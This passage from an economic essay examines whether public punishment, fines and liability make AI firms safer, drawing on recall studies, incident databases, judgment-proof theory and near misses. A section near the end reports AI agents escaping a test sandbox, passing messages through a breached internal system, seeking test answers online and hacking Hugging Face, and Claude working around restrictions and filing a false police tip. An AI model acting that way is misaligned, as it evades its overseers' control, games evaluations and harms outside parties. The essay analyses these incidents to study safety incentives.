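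The evidence that people respond too little to numbers is more consistent. In the best-known example, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. One group heard that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Nobody had to pay. The questionnaire also described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so some people may reasonably have thought all three numbers were small. Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, helped fund the research and stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. But many other surveys have found that people's answers rise far more slowly than the size of the problem.

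Punishment may be no better matched to the scale of harm. *The Scope-Severity Paradox* (Nordgren and McDonnell, 2011) found that study participants recommended lighter penalties for wrongdoers who had harmed many people than for those who had harmed a few, apparently because a crowd is harder to imagine than a few individuals. It also found that American juries from 2000 to 2009 awarded higher punitive damages when negligence had hurt fewer people. Cases with many victims differ in other ways, so the verdicts are only suggestive.

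News coverage distorts the picture of harm that reaches jurors and customers. Combs and Slovic (1979) counted stories in two American newspapers and found about three times as many articles about murder as about disease, even though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's guesses about causes of death had similar biases.

If customers and officials respond this way to AI, a company's losses will depend far more on the number of memorable cases than on the number of victims. An error that slightly harms ten million people might cost the company no more than one that slightly harms ten thousand, and possibly less than one that kills one person whose photograph appears in the news.

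### Failures with different features

Five features seem likely to affect what a failure costs the firm: whether it happens suddenly, whether outsiders can see it, whether they can trace it to one company, whether it hurts customers, and whether it is easy to picture. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Failure and example | Sudden | Visible | Traceable to one firm | Hurts customers | Easy to picture | Punishment seen |
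|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical accident: Cruise's car drags a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Permits suspended, then the business closed |
| Public mistake: Bard's astronomy error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | Nearly 8% of Alphabet's value, soon regained |
| Abusive output: Grok undresses real people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Three countries blocked it for a few weeks at most |
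| Death after long chats: the Raine case | Only at the end | Once the family sued | Yes, though OpenAI disputes the cause | Yes | Yes | Lawsuits, but no visible loss of users |
| Security failure: hackers trick Meta's AI assistant into giving them Instagram accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | For cyber incidents generally, about 0.8% of share value, perhaps nothing |
| Unequal performance: speech recognition works worse for Black speakers | No | Only in tests | Yes | Yes | No | None visible |
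| Slow emotional dependence on a chatbot | No | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No | None visible |
| Fraud with AI tools: a fake video call | Yes | To the victim | Rarely | Mostly not | Yes | Little or none for the toolmaker |
| Damage to public information: news sites lose their readers | No | Partly | Partly | Not obviously | No | Some lawsuits from publishers |

Nine chosen examples can't establish a rule, and some are famous partly because the punishment made news. Still, the heaviest penalties don't seem to come from hurting customers. Cruise and Grok mostly hurt other people, and governments imposed the penalties. Vividness may matter most when third parties are harmed. They can't take their business elsewhere, but officials can act for them, usually only after someone has noticed the harm.

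Speech recognition shows how a harm to customers can go unpunished. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. A Black customer would notice that the software often made mistakes, but couldn't tell that it made fewer for other people. All five companies had the same problem, so switching among them would not have avoided it.

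Fraud can be sudden and easy to picture and still cost the toolmaker nothing. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The story was reported around the world, but it embarrassed Arup rather than any particular maker of deepfake software. Public anger can't reduce a firm's sales when nobody knows which firm made the tool, and this is common. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 had no named company or other organization behind the AI system.

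### Harms that customers like

Some failures even raise the firm's profit, at least for a while. A user may come to rely on a chatbot for company and see less of other people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many of them may be well, but the protests over GPT-4o's removal suggested that those who are not will be among the last to cancel their subscriptions.

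Blame is also hard to establish. In a 2025 experiment, Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A court would face the same difficulty with a single user, and there might be no death or other event to prompt a lawsuit.

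A feature that customers find convenient can also damage public information. When Google answers a question with an AI summary, people have less reason to visit the sites that supplied the facts. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without. People may have asked different questions in the two cases, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

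Publishers who lose readers to AI summaries can sue, as Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, did in September 2025. But a town whose newspaper closes has no obvious claim against anyone, and its residents may keep using the summaries because each one saves them a little time.

Fraud also brings in money when the firm sells advertising. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, whose social networks carry many fraudulent advertisements, some with AI-made videos of celebrities. According to the documents, Meta earned about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. Meta said the documents gave a selective view and that it fought fraud aggressively. If the figures are right, the expected fines came to less than two months of that income.

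## Does punishment make firms safer or only quieter?

Even a loss much larger than the fines Meta expected makes a firm safer only if preventing the failure is the cheapest way to avoid that loss. Other responses are often cheaper. A firm can keep an incident quiet, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging from its report to federal regulators. It can blame somebody else, advertise, or settle with the victims on secret terms. It can also fix only what made the news. A chatbot maker, for example, might block one notorious conversation but leave the chatbot just as likely to fail when a user phrases things differently.

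In the condition L = d × (R + F), silence reduces d, advertising reduces R, and a private settlement may reduce both d and F. Each lowers the firm's expected loss without changing the chance of another failure.

### Do carmakers learn from recalls?

In 1983 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that General Motors was trying to avoid a recall by persuading the government that it isn't dangerous for a car's rear wheel and axle to fall off. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) cites the story as a reason to doubt that carmakers take recalls seriously, but its results are more encouraging.

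Researchers followed 27 makes of car sold in the United States from 1995 to 2011. When a make recalled more cars relative to its sales, it had fewer recalls two years later, and vehicle faults injured fewer people. An increase of one standard deviation in this recall rate was followed by about four to seven fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of 70. But recalls varied so much in size that this increase amounts to about four times a make's annual sales, so an ordinary recall would have a much smaller effect.

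Some of that improvement may come from garages repairing the faulty cars. To look for evidence that companies learn from recalls, Kalaignanam and colleagues used a survey that asks buyers about problems in their first 90 days with a new car. Buyers reported fewer problems the year after a large recall, and the survey included models that the company had not recalled. Companies whose models shared more parts and factories improved more, as one would expect if engineers applied lessons from one model to another. But the survey counts every kind of problem, including many that have little to do with safety.

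The improvement was clear among brands with poor public ratings but undetectable among highly rated ones. Kalaignanam and colleagues think a good reputation softens the public's reaction to a recall, which gives the company less reason to improve. This fits poorly with Klein and Leffler's theory, in which the brands with the most to lose should try hardest. Highly rated brands may also have had less room to improve.

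Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, asked whether carmakers learn more from voluntary recalls or from those that officials force on them. Researchers usually call a recall voluntary if the company starts it before the regulator opens an investigation (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022, *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*). Using American recalls from 1966 to 1999, Haunschild and Rhee found that voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. They attribute at least part of the difference to shallower learning after forced recalls.

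Their measure leaves room for another explanation, because a company that gets better at acting before the regulator does will have fewer forced recalls even if its cars are as faulty as ever. Other research doesn't settle the matter. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* describes earlier findings as mixed on whether experience of recalls prevents later ones.

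If voluntary recalls do teach more, investors give companies little immediate encouragement to choose them. *Corporate Motivations of Product Recall Strategy* (2014) cites evidence that share prices do no better after voluntary recalls than after forced ones. The rewards may come later. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a marketing institute's summary of research on 280 recalls, reports that companies best protect their long-term value by starting a recall voluntarily and making amends afterwards. However, well-run companies may be more likely to do both, which could explain the result, and a long-term benefit may not persuade a manager who is worried about next week's share price.

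### Mines that had to show investors their safety records

In 2010 Congress required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The rule covers violations, citations and deaths, and companies must also file a separate notice after receiving certain serious orders, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). The government's mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, so the law made almost nothing new public, but it put the records where investors were more likely to see them.

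Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not. The disclosures reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. The fall in citations is more convincing because inspectors issue them, whereas mines report their own injuries and could just have reported fewer of them. Fewer inspections can't explain the fall in citations, since the 11% is per hour of inspection, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

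The safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in labour productivity relative to privately held mines, which also suggests that managers changed how people worked.

Investors reacted more strongly to a serious safety problem when the company reported it in a financial filing, even though it was already public on the agency's website. The typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the problem appeared only on the website, a difference about as large as an airline's share-price loss on the first day after a fatal crash. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much. The filing therefore raised d, even though what had happened underground was the same.

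Woody objects that the law burdens some mine owners and exempts the rest, and that it stretches the legal concept of what matters to investors. A similar rule for AI would miss developers that aren't registered with the SEC. It would also need a consistent record of violations to count. Mine inspectors create one by issuing citations under a common set of rules, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell investors and, as Allmendinger and colleagues found, seldom mention particular incidents.

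Punishment may also do less to prevent the worst accidents. After a death at an American mine, the government inspects more and imposes larger penalties, and less severe accidents fall by about 14%. Severe accidents don't change significantly, but they are so rare that a real improvement would be hard to detect.

### What AI companies do after an incident

AI has no comparable injury counts, so researchers have studied what companies reportedly did after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the responses described in one news article about each of 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases. The model classified responses in 6,893 entries. Many of these had more than one response, so the shares below overlap. The ranges cover the three databases.

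| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the AI system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The model found no response in another 2,803 entries, or 29% of the total. But some of those articles did not describe an AI incident, so companies did not necessarily ignore 29% of incidents. Restrictions appeared in between 14 and 18% of all entries.

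Companies probably changed their systems more often than the study found. They rarely announce technical repairs, and the study used only the first article linked to each incident, which a journalist may have written before the company had time to do much. Companies also probably avoided responsibility more often than 3 or 4% of the time, because journalists seldom write about silence or delay.

A reported restriction doesn't always last. CNET, a technology news site, had to correct more than half of its AI-written articles and told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate them. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

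In another case, Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, which had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812. Air Canada had said that it would update the chatbot, so a company can contest the blame and still fix the product.

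*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) searched 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database for companies' own accounts of their failures. In 2023, the database's editors began marking reports in which a developer or operator publicly acknowledged an incident. Only 48 of the incidents had a marked report. Most of the 163 marked reports turned out to describe the reactions of other people, such as victims and legislators, or statements that companies made only when a journalist or regulator asked.

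Only five reports were official statements the responsible company had volunteered. They included Microsoft's response to Tay's racist messages, Google's to Gemini's historical pictures, and a security-robot operator's after its robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

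Companies that spoke only when asked often blamed someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles under invented authors' names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a program for detecting sepsis was far less accurate in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

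Companies didn't seem more likely to respond when it was clear whom to blame. Incidents in which one known organization had both built and operated the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a marked response. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies answer more fully to organizations than to ordinary users. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but when one of its systems harmed another organization, it began a formal inquiry within a month.

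The count of 48 marked incidents is a poor estimate of how often companies respond, because it depends on what journalists wrote and the editors marked. In Le Jeune and colleagues' sample, companies changed or withdrew the chatbot in nearly a third of cases. The studies agree more closely that companies sometimes visibly change a product after an incident but very rarely publish enough for a rival to avoid the same mistake.

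### Naming companies in a public audit

An audit can give a clearer answer than news reports because the auditor can test the same product again. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong far more often about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. The audit named IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

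*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up on the companies named in the first audit. Within seven months, they had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not part of the first audit, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

There are no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so we can't tell whether they had improved too. Still, three companies are unlikely to have made such large improvements within months of the audit by coincidence. The auditors had measured unequal performance, which markets normally ignore, and reported the figures by company without waiting for a dramatic accident.

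The named companies also knew exactly which test they had failed, so they could improve on it without checking whether their programs had similar problems with other groups or tasks. Four years later, in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still found it difficult to turn audits like theirs into corporate accountability.

### How a heavier penalty can encourage silence

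An outside auditor can't find every fault. The company often learns of a failure first and must decide whether to tell anyone, so it partly controls d. Suppose that a failure which the company reports costs it R + F. If it stays silent, the truth comes out with probability d, and the company then loses R + F plus an extra amount C for having concealed the failure. A company that cares only about money will report when

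R + F < d × (R + F + C)

Suppose five AI companies use software with the same hidden fault. As in the earlier example, each has a 10% chance of a failure that would do $100 million of harm. One of them has this failure, but outsiders don't yet know that its software was responsible. If the company says nothing, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out, and concealment would then cost it an extra $50 million.

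If R + F is $10 million, the company reports, because reporting costs it $10 million and silence costs it an expected $12 million. Each of its four rivals can then remove the fault for $500,000, which cuts that rival's chance of failure from 10% to 2% and prevents $8 million of expected harm. After subtracting their cost, the four repairs are worth $30 million to society.

Suppose the government raises fines until R + F is $50 million, to make AI safer. Reporting then costs the company $50 million, while silence costs an expected $20 million (20% of $100 million). So the company stays silent, the fault remains in its rivals' products, and society loses the $30 million benefit.

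The larger penalty raises the company's expected loss from a failure from $10 million to $20 million. But in the earlier example a company spends nothing on care until that loss exceeds $20 million, so none of the five companies becomes more careful. The industry becomes less safe because it loses information without gaining any care. With other numbers, extra care could make up for the lost information, but each increase in the fine would still widen the gap between the cost of reporting and the cost of silence.

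Several changes to the rules would reverse the company's choice.

| Rule | Cost of reporting ($m) | Expected cost of silence ($m) | Company's choice | Company's own chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty | 10 | 12 | Report | 10% |
| Heavy penalty | 50 | 20 | Stay silent | 10% |
| Heavy penalty, cut to $15m for prompt reporting | 15 | 20 | Report | 10% |
| Heavy penalty, extra loss for concealment raised to $250m | 50 | 60 | Report | 4% |
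| Heavy penalty, chance of discovery raised to 60% | 50 | 60 | Report | 4% |

Lighter treatment for prompt reporting gets the information to rivals, but it also makes failures cheaper for the company, so it doesn't make the company more careful. Punishing concealment more severely avoids this problem, as does making discovery more likely, for example by giving investigators access to company records or protecting employees who speak up. The company then faces the full $50 million whenever it fails, and spends $1.8 million on care to make failure less likely.

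A regulator can reduce a fine but can't make customers forgive the company. If $30 million of the $50 million were reputational loss, the company would stay silent even if the regulator waived the whole fine, because the remaining $30 million would still exceed the $20 million. In that case, the regulator would also have to keep the company's name confidential when sharing the lesson with others.

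American aviation has had a system like this since the 1970s. Pilots can report mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

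## Can reputation deter harms larger than the firm?

The failures in the worked examples so far were small enough for the company to pay for and survive, whether it reported them or hid them. Some of the harms feared from AI are much larger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses two earlier disasters to indicate their size: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman argues that someone could use an AI system to spread a more dangerous virus or sabotage power grids, and that no AI company could pay for the damage by itself. Angry customers and investors could do no more than ruin such a company.

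### The most a firm can lose

Let V be what a firm is worth to its owners, including its current assets and expected profits. Reputational loss reduces those profits, and fines and damages come out of whatever is left. Together they can't cost the owners more than V, because shareholders lose their shares if the company goes bankrupt but the law protects the rest of their property. The firm's expected loss L therefore stops rising once the harm H exceeds V.

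The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. Preventing a catastrophe presumably costs far more than preventing an ordinary accident, so take the same example in billions of dollars instead of millions, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if the firm spends nothing on care. As before, the firm's best choice leaves a chance of 2/L, and the best choice for society leaves 2/H. If a catastrophe would certainly cost the firm everything, L equals V, and

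chance the firm accepts ÷ chance society wants = (2/V) ÷ (2/H) = H/V

A firm worth $500 billion that could do $10 trillion of harm therefore runs 20 times the right risk.

| Harm ($bn) | Most the firm can lose ($bn) | Chance the firm accepts | Chance society wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.02% |

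In the last row, the firm spends $6.4 billion on care when it should spend $12.4 billion. Spending the additional $6 billion would cut the expected harm by $38 billion.

The 2 in the formula reflects the cost of care and cancels out, so the ratio is 20 whether safety is cheap or expensive. The ratio does depend on how quickly extra spending reduces the risk. If doubling spending always halved the risk, the ratio would be the square root of H/V, or about 4.5.

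The example also assumes that the company loses everything, which it may not. If there were only an even chance that anyone would trace the catastrophe to the company, L would be $250 billion and the ratio would be 40. Governments find it hard to let an industry fail if they consider it vital to the economy or national security, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear.

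### The judgment-proof problem

Economists and lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also credit Summers (1983) and Landes and Posner (1984) with early analyses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish a defendant who can't pay (a low V in the notation used here) from one whom nobody catches (a low d).

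Shavell pointed out that judgment-proof firms also take up activities they should avoid. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the AI system in the worked example is worth $20 billion, both to its maker and to society. The maker spends $6.4 billion on care and expects to lose another $2 billion (0.4% of $500 billion), so it goes ahead. But at that level of care, the expected harm is $40 billion and the system costs society $46.4 billion. With the right amount of care, it would have cost society $14.4 billion and been worth building.

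The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. A firm that takes proper care avoids liability entirely, which is a bigger reward than a somewhat lower chance of having to pay. In the worked example, where the harm is $10 trillion, a firm worth at least $3.7 trillion would spend the full $12.4 billion on care. The $500 billion firm would still skimp, because doing so costs it only $8.4 billion. The rule also requires a court to decide what proper care is, which is hard when the technology is this new.

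Limited assets can even encourage some care. Beard (1990) noted that if a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, so they bear part of the cost of care. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, observed that this effect is smaller for rarer accidents. When the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4%, the effect reduces the firm's cost of care by only about 0.4%.

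Firms can also lower V on purpose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that American companies responded to growing liability for long-term hazards by moving dangerous work into small, separate corporations that had little to lose.

### When fear of ruin helps

Shavell's model counts only what a firm owns now. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes work by Evans and Gilpatric (2017), who added that the owners of an insolvent firm also lose its future profits. This gives owners a survival motive, which can make them fear an accident far more than its size would justify.

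Suppose a start-up has $10 billion in the bank, will be worth $500 billion if it survives, and faces a $20 billion claim. If the claim bankrupts the company, the owners lose $500 billion over a harm of $20 billion. In practice, investors would probably lend such a valuable company the money to pay the claim, so bankruptcy is most likely when the accident has also frightened investors. Evans and Gilpatric found that when accident claims are the main threat to a firm's survival, the firm may take more care than one that could pay every claim in full.

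This is a good reply to Shavell's original model, but it doesn't remove the limit in the table, because V already includes future profits. The survival motive gives a company with little cash a strong reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, but no stronger reason to prevent a $10 trillion one.

The motive to avoid bankruptcy can also work against safety. If a firm is more likely to fail through low profits than through an accident, spending on care makes bankruptcy more likely. Evans and Gilpatric found that such a firm will take even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

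There is good evidence that firms in financial trouble cut corners. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 bankrupt American firms with permits to release limited amounts of pollution into public waters. They exceeded their limits 50% more often as bankruptcy approached. After they filed, their compliance returned to its level from well before the filing, which makes it less likely that general carelessness caused both the pollution and the bankruptcies. Rose (1990) similarly found that less profitable airlines had more accidents.

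### Which kind of fear frontier AI firms have

Cristian Trout concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that for many frontier AI firms, which build the most advanced models, the most obvious threat to survival is probably falling behind a competitor. When he wrote, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. A start-up valued that highly has to keep growing quickly, because its backers may leave if it stalls, and it will then have to close or sell itself to someone more aggressive.

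Friedman quotes xAI founder Elon Musk, who described "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the film *Terminator* come true. He then concluded that the technology was coming whether or not he took part, and decided to go as fast as possible.

In the worked example, a race could make the firm accept much more risk. Suppose each billion dollars spent on care delays the $500 billion firm enough to add one percentage point to the chance that a rival wins and the firm becomes worthless. The expected loss from that delay is $5 billion, so each billion dollars of care costs the firm $6 billion in total. The firm will then stop adding care when the chance of catastrophe is 2.4%, which is six times the risk it would accept without the race and 120 times the right level.

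The figure of one percentage point is only a guess. Evans and Gilpatric also warned that their results are less clear-cut for a firm with one big product that will either succeed or fail. A frontier AI start-up is arguably that kind of firm.

Trout expects competition to encourage work on stopping chatbots from inventing facts, because the firm that succeeds will win customers. Research into rare catastrophes brings no such advantage. As evidence that companies neglect it, Trout points to reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, about 70% also said that safety research should get more priority. This evidence is what we would expect if companies were acting on the survival motive, but it doesn't measure how much they should be spending.

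Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness was probably not the main problem. Trout tested this with a liability of $20 billion, chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Microsoft or Alphabet could pay that, and OpenAI probably could too, since it is less than 3% of investors' February 2026 valuation of the company. A $10 trillion harm is 500 times as large. Trout's conclusion is reasonable for a very bad accident, but it doesn't extend to a harm on the scale of a pandemic.

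People who run AI companies might also fear for their own lives. Several have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and if a catastrophe could kill them and their families, they would have more to lose than V. But an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway will not expect stopping to make them much safer, and some may even feel safer if they build it first.

### Why rare disasters teach so little

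L affects a firm's behaviour only if its managers believe in it, and after a long run without disaster they may come to think there is nothing to fear. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing anyone before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights is 79%, so the clean record was very weak evidence for the managers' view. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

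An AI company would have the same difficulty. If its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.4%, it has a 96% chance of avoiding one for ten years. At 2.4% a year, the chance is still 78%, so the company can learn very little from a safe decade about which risk it is running. It would need about 750 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 0.4% with 95% confidence, but its products change completely every year or two.

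Psychological biases make this problem worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarizes research showing that people either exaggerate very small probabilities or round them down to zero, and that they judge a risk by how easily they can remember an example. Studies of managers have found similar biases. Firms in older industries that have been through catastrophes tend to handle such risks better, but the frontier AI industry is young, and founders of technology companies are unusually optimistic.

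Even a manager who estimates the risk correctly may have little reason to act on it. John Downer, who studies the safety of complex technologies, notes that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. If the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.4%, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 98% chance of leaving before one happens, while the money saved on safety improves the accounts every year.

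A 1975 change in the law required each American nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. This gave operators a financial reason to watch one another, but they did not start inspecting one another's plants until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Apparently they needed a real accident before they took the liability seriously.

### What a near miss would have to cost

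Near misses might make up for the lack of disasters, because they happen more often and a firm can afford to pay for them. Suppose that an AI company has 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and that the same care prevents both. Each catastrophe it avoids then also saves it the cost of 100 near misses, so its expected loss per catastrophe is

L = V + 100 × cost of a near miss

For L to reach $10 trillion when V is $500 billion, each near miss would have to cost the company $95 billion if there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, or $9.5 billion if there were 1,000. These are enormous penalties for incidents that did little damage, but a $500 billion company could pay them.

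A near miss can also correct a manager's estimate of the risk without causing any loss, but people often draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the manager nearly as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it simply went well, and much lower when it failed.

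### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The AI industry had a serious near miss in July 2026. OpenAI was training and testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Around 4 July, an outage led the company to discover that the agents had broken into one of its internal systems and were using it to exchange messages, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

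By 6 July OpenAI had removed the messages and closed the gap. It believed it had solved the problem and resumed training. Two days later, the agents found another way to communicate. They then began looking outside the company for the answers to their test questions, and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realize its test was linked to the break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about login details that had turned up in its investigation.

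Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The next day, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an agent had escaped confinement during a security test. Few AI incidents have been as vivid. SANS Internet Storm Center, which reports on computer security, agreed that the incident made a memorable headline but thought most of its lessons were old ones, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code, although the attacker's speed and independence were new.

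The previous section's reasoning about silence implies that OpenAI had little to gain from hiding its part. Another company had suffered the break-in, had already announced it and might well have traced it. The earlier break-in affected only OpenAI's own systems, so outsiders were much less likely to discover it, and it became public only in August. Near misses that stay inside a company are the easiest to keep quiet, though they may be the most useful warnings.

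On 26 August, OpenAI published a full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and a link to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The causes OpenAI discussed included difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop and gaps in the safeguards around internal tests. Few of the companies in the AI Incident Database have published anything nearly as detailed.

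### What the companies and regulators did next

On 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

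Anthropic then disclosed similar problems of its own on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam, but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

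The US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating both companies that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. But the commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which doesn't fit these incidents well because neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police were misled customers.

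Customers' reactions are much harder to measure, because no public figure isolates a loss of users or revenue from these incidents. Any loss was probably not large. The victims were outsiders, like the pedestrian in the Cruise case, and someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails had no reason to think it had become worse at that. Investors' reactions are also hard to measure, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July, and OpenAI's $730 billion valuation dates from five months before the break-in. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the same month that it disclosed its own incidents, so it evidently didn't expect them to deter investors.

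### Did the warnings work?

There is a fairly strong case that the incidents strengthened the companies' safety incentives. OpenAI interrupted its most valuable work twice without a regulator's order. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cut off the internet access that had made the incidents possible, which should prevent other incidents as well as a repeat of one particular break-in. Anthropic also published problems that outsiders had mostly not noticed, and a public scandal at its main rival may have encouraged it to look for them. Any managers who had been treating the risk of losing control of an agent as zero can hardly do so now.

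The financial cost was probably too small to have the same effect. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and at its 2025 rate the company would take in about $0.9 billion in revenue over that time. If the pauses cost it that much, the loss was about a hundredth of the $95 billion in the example with 100 near misses per catastrophe, and about a tenth of the $9.5 billion in the example with 1,000.

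The true cost could be higher, because a month's delay may help a rival. If the delay cut OpenAI's February valuation by just 1%, the loss would be about $7 billion, close to the smaller of the two targets. But a loss that large would give a company racing its rivals a strong reason to keep its next pause short, or to avoid one if nobody outside the company knew about the incident.

OpenAI's record over the summer also suggests that it was learning one failure at a time. Its first repair in July lasted two days. In August it announced a two-week pause, and another model had reached the internet within about three weeks of the pause's scheduled end.

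## What could supply the missing incentive?

OpenAI voluntarily paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawyers and economists have proposed rules that would make carelessness expensive even when customers don't react. Some of these rules address harms too large for one firm to pay for, and others address disasters too rare to learn from, hidden failures, or harm to people who aren't customers.

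### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes shared residual liability for catastrophes. If a frontier AI firm owed more in damages than it could pay, the other frontier firms would have to cover the rest. American states already treat insurers this way. When one fails, a guaranty association collects money from the others to pay the failed insurer's policyholders.

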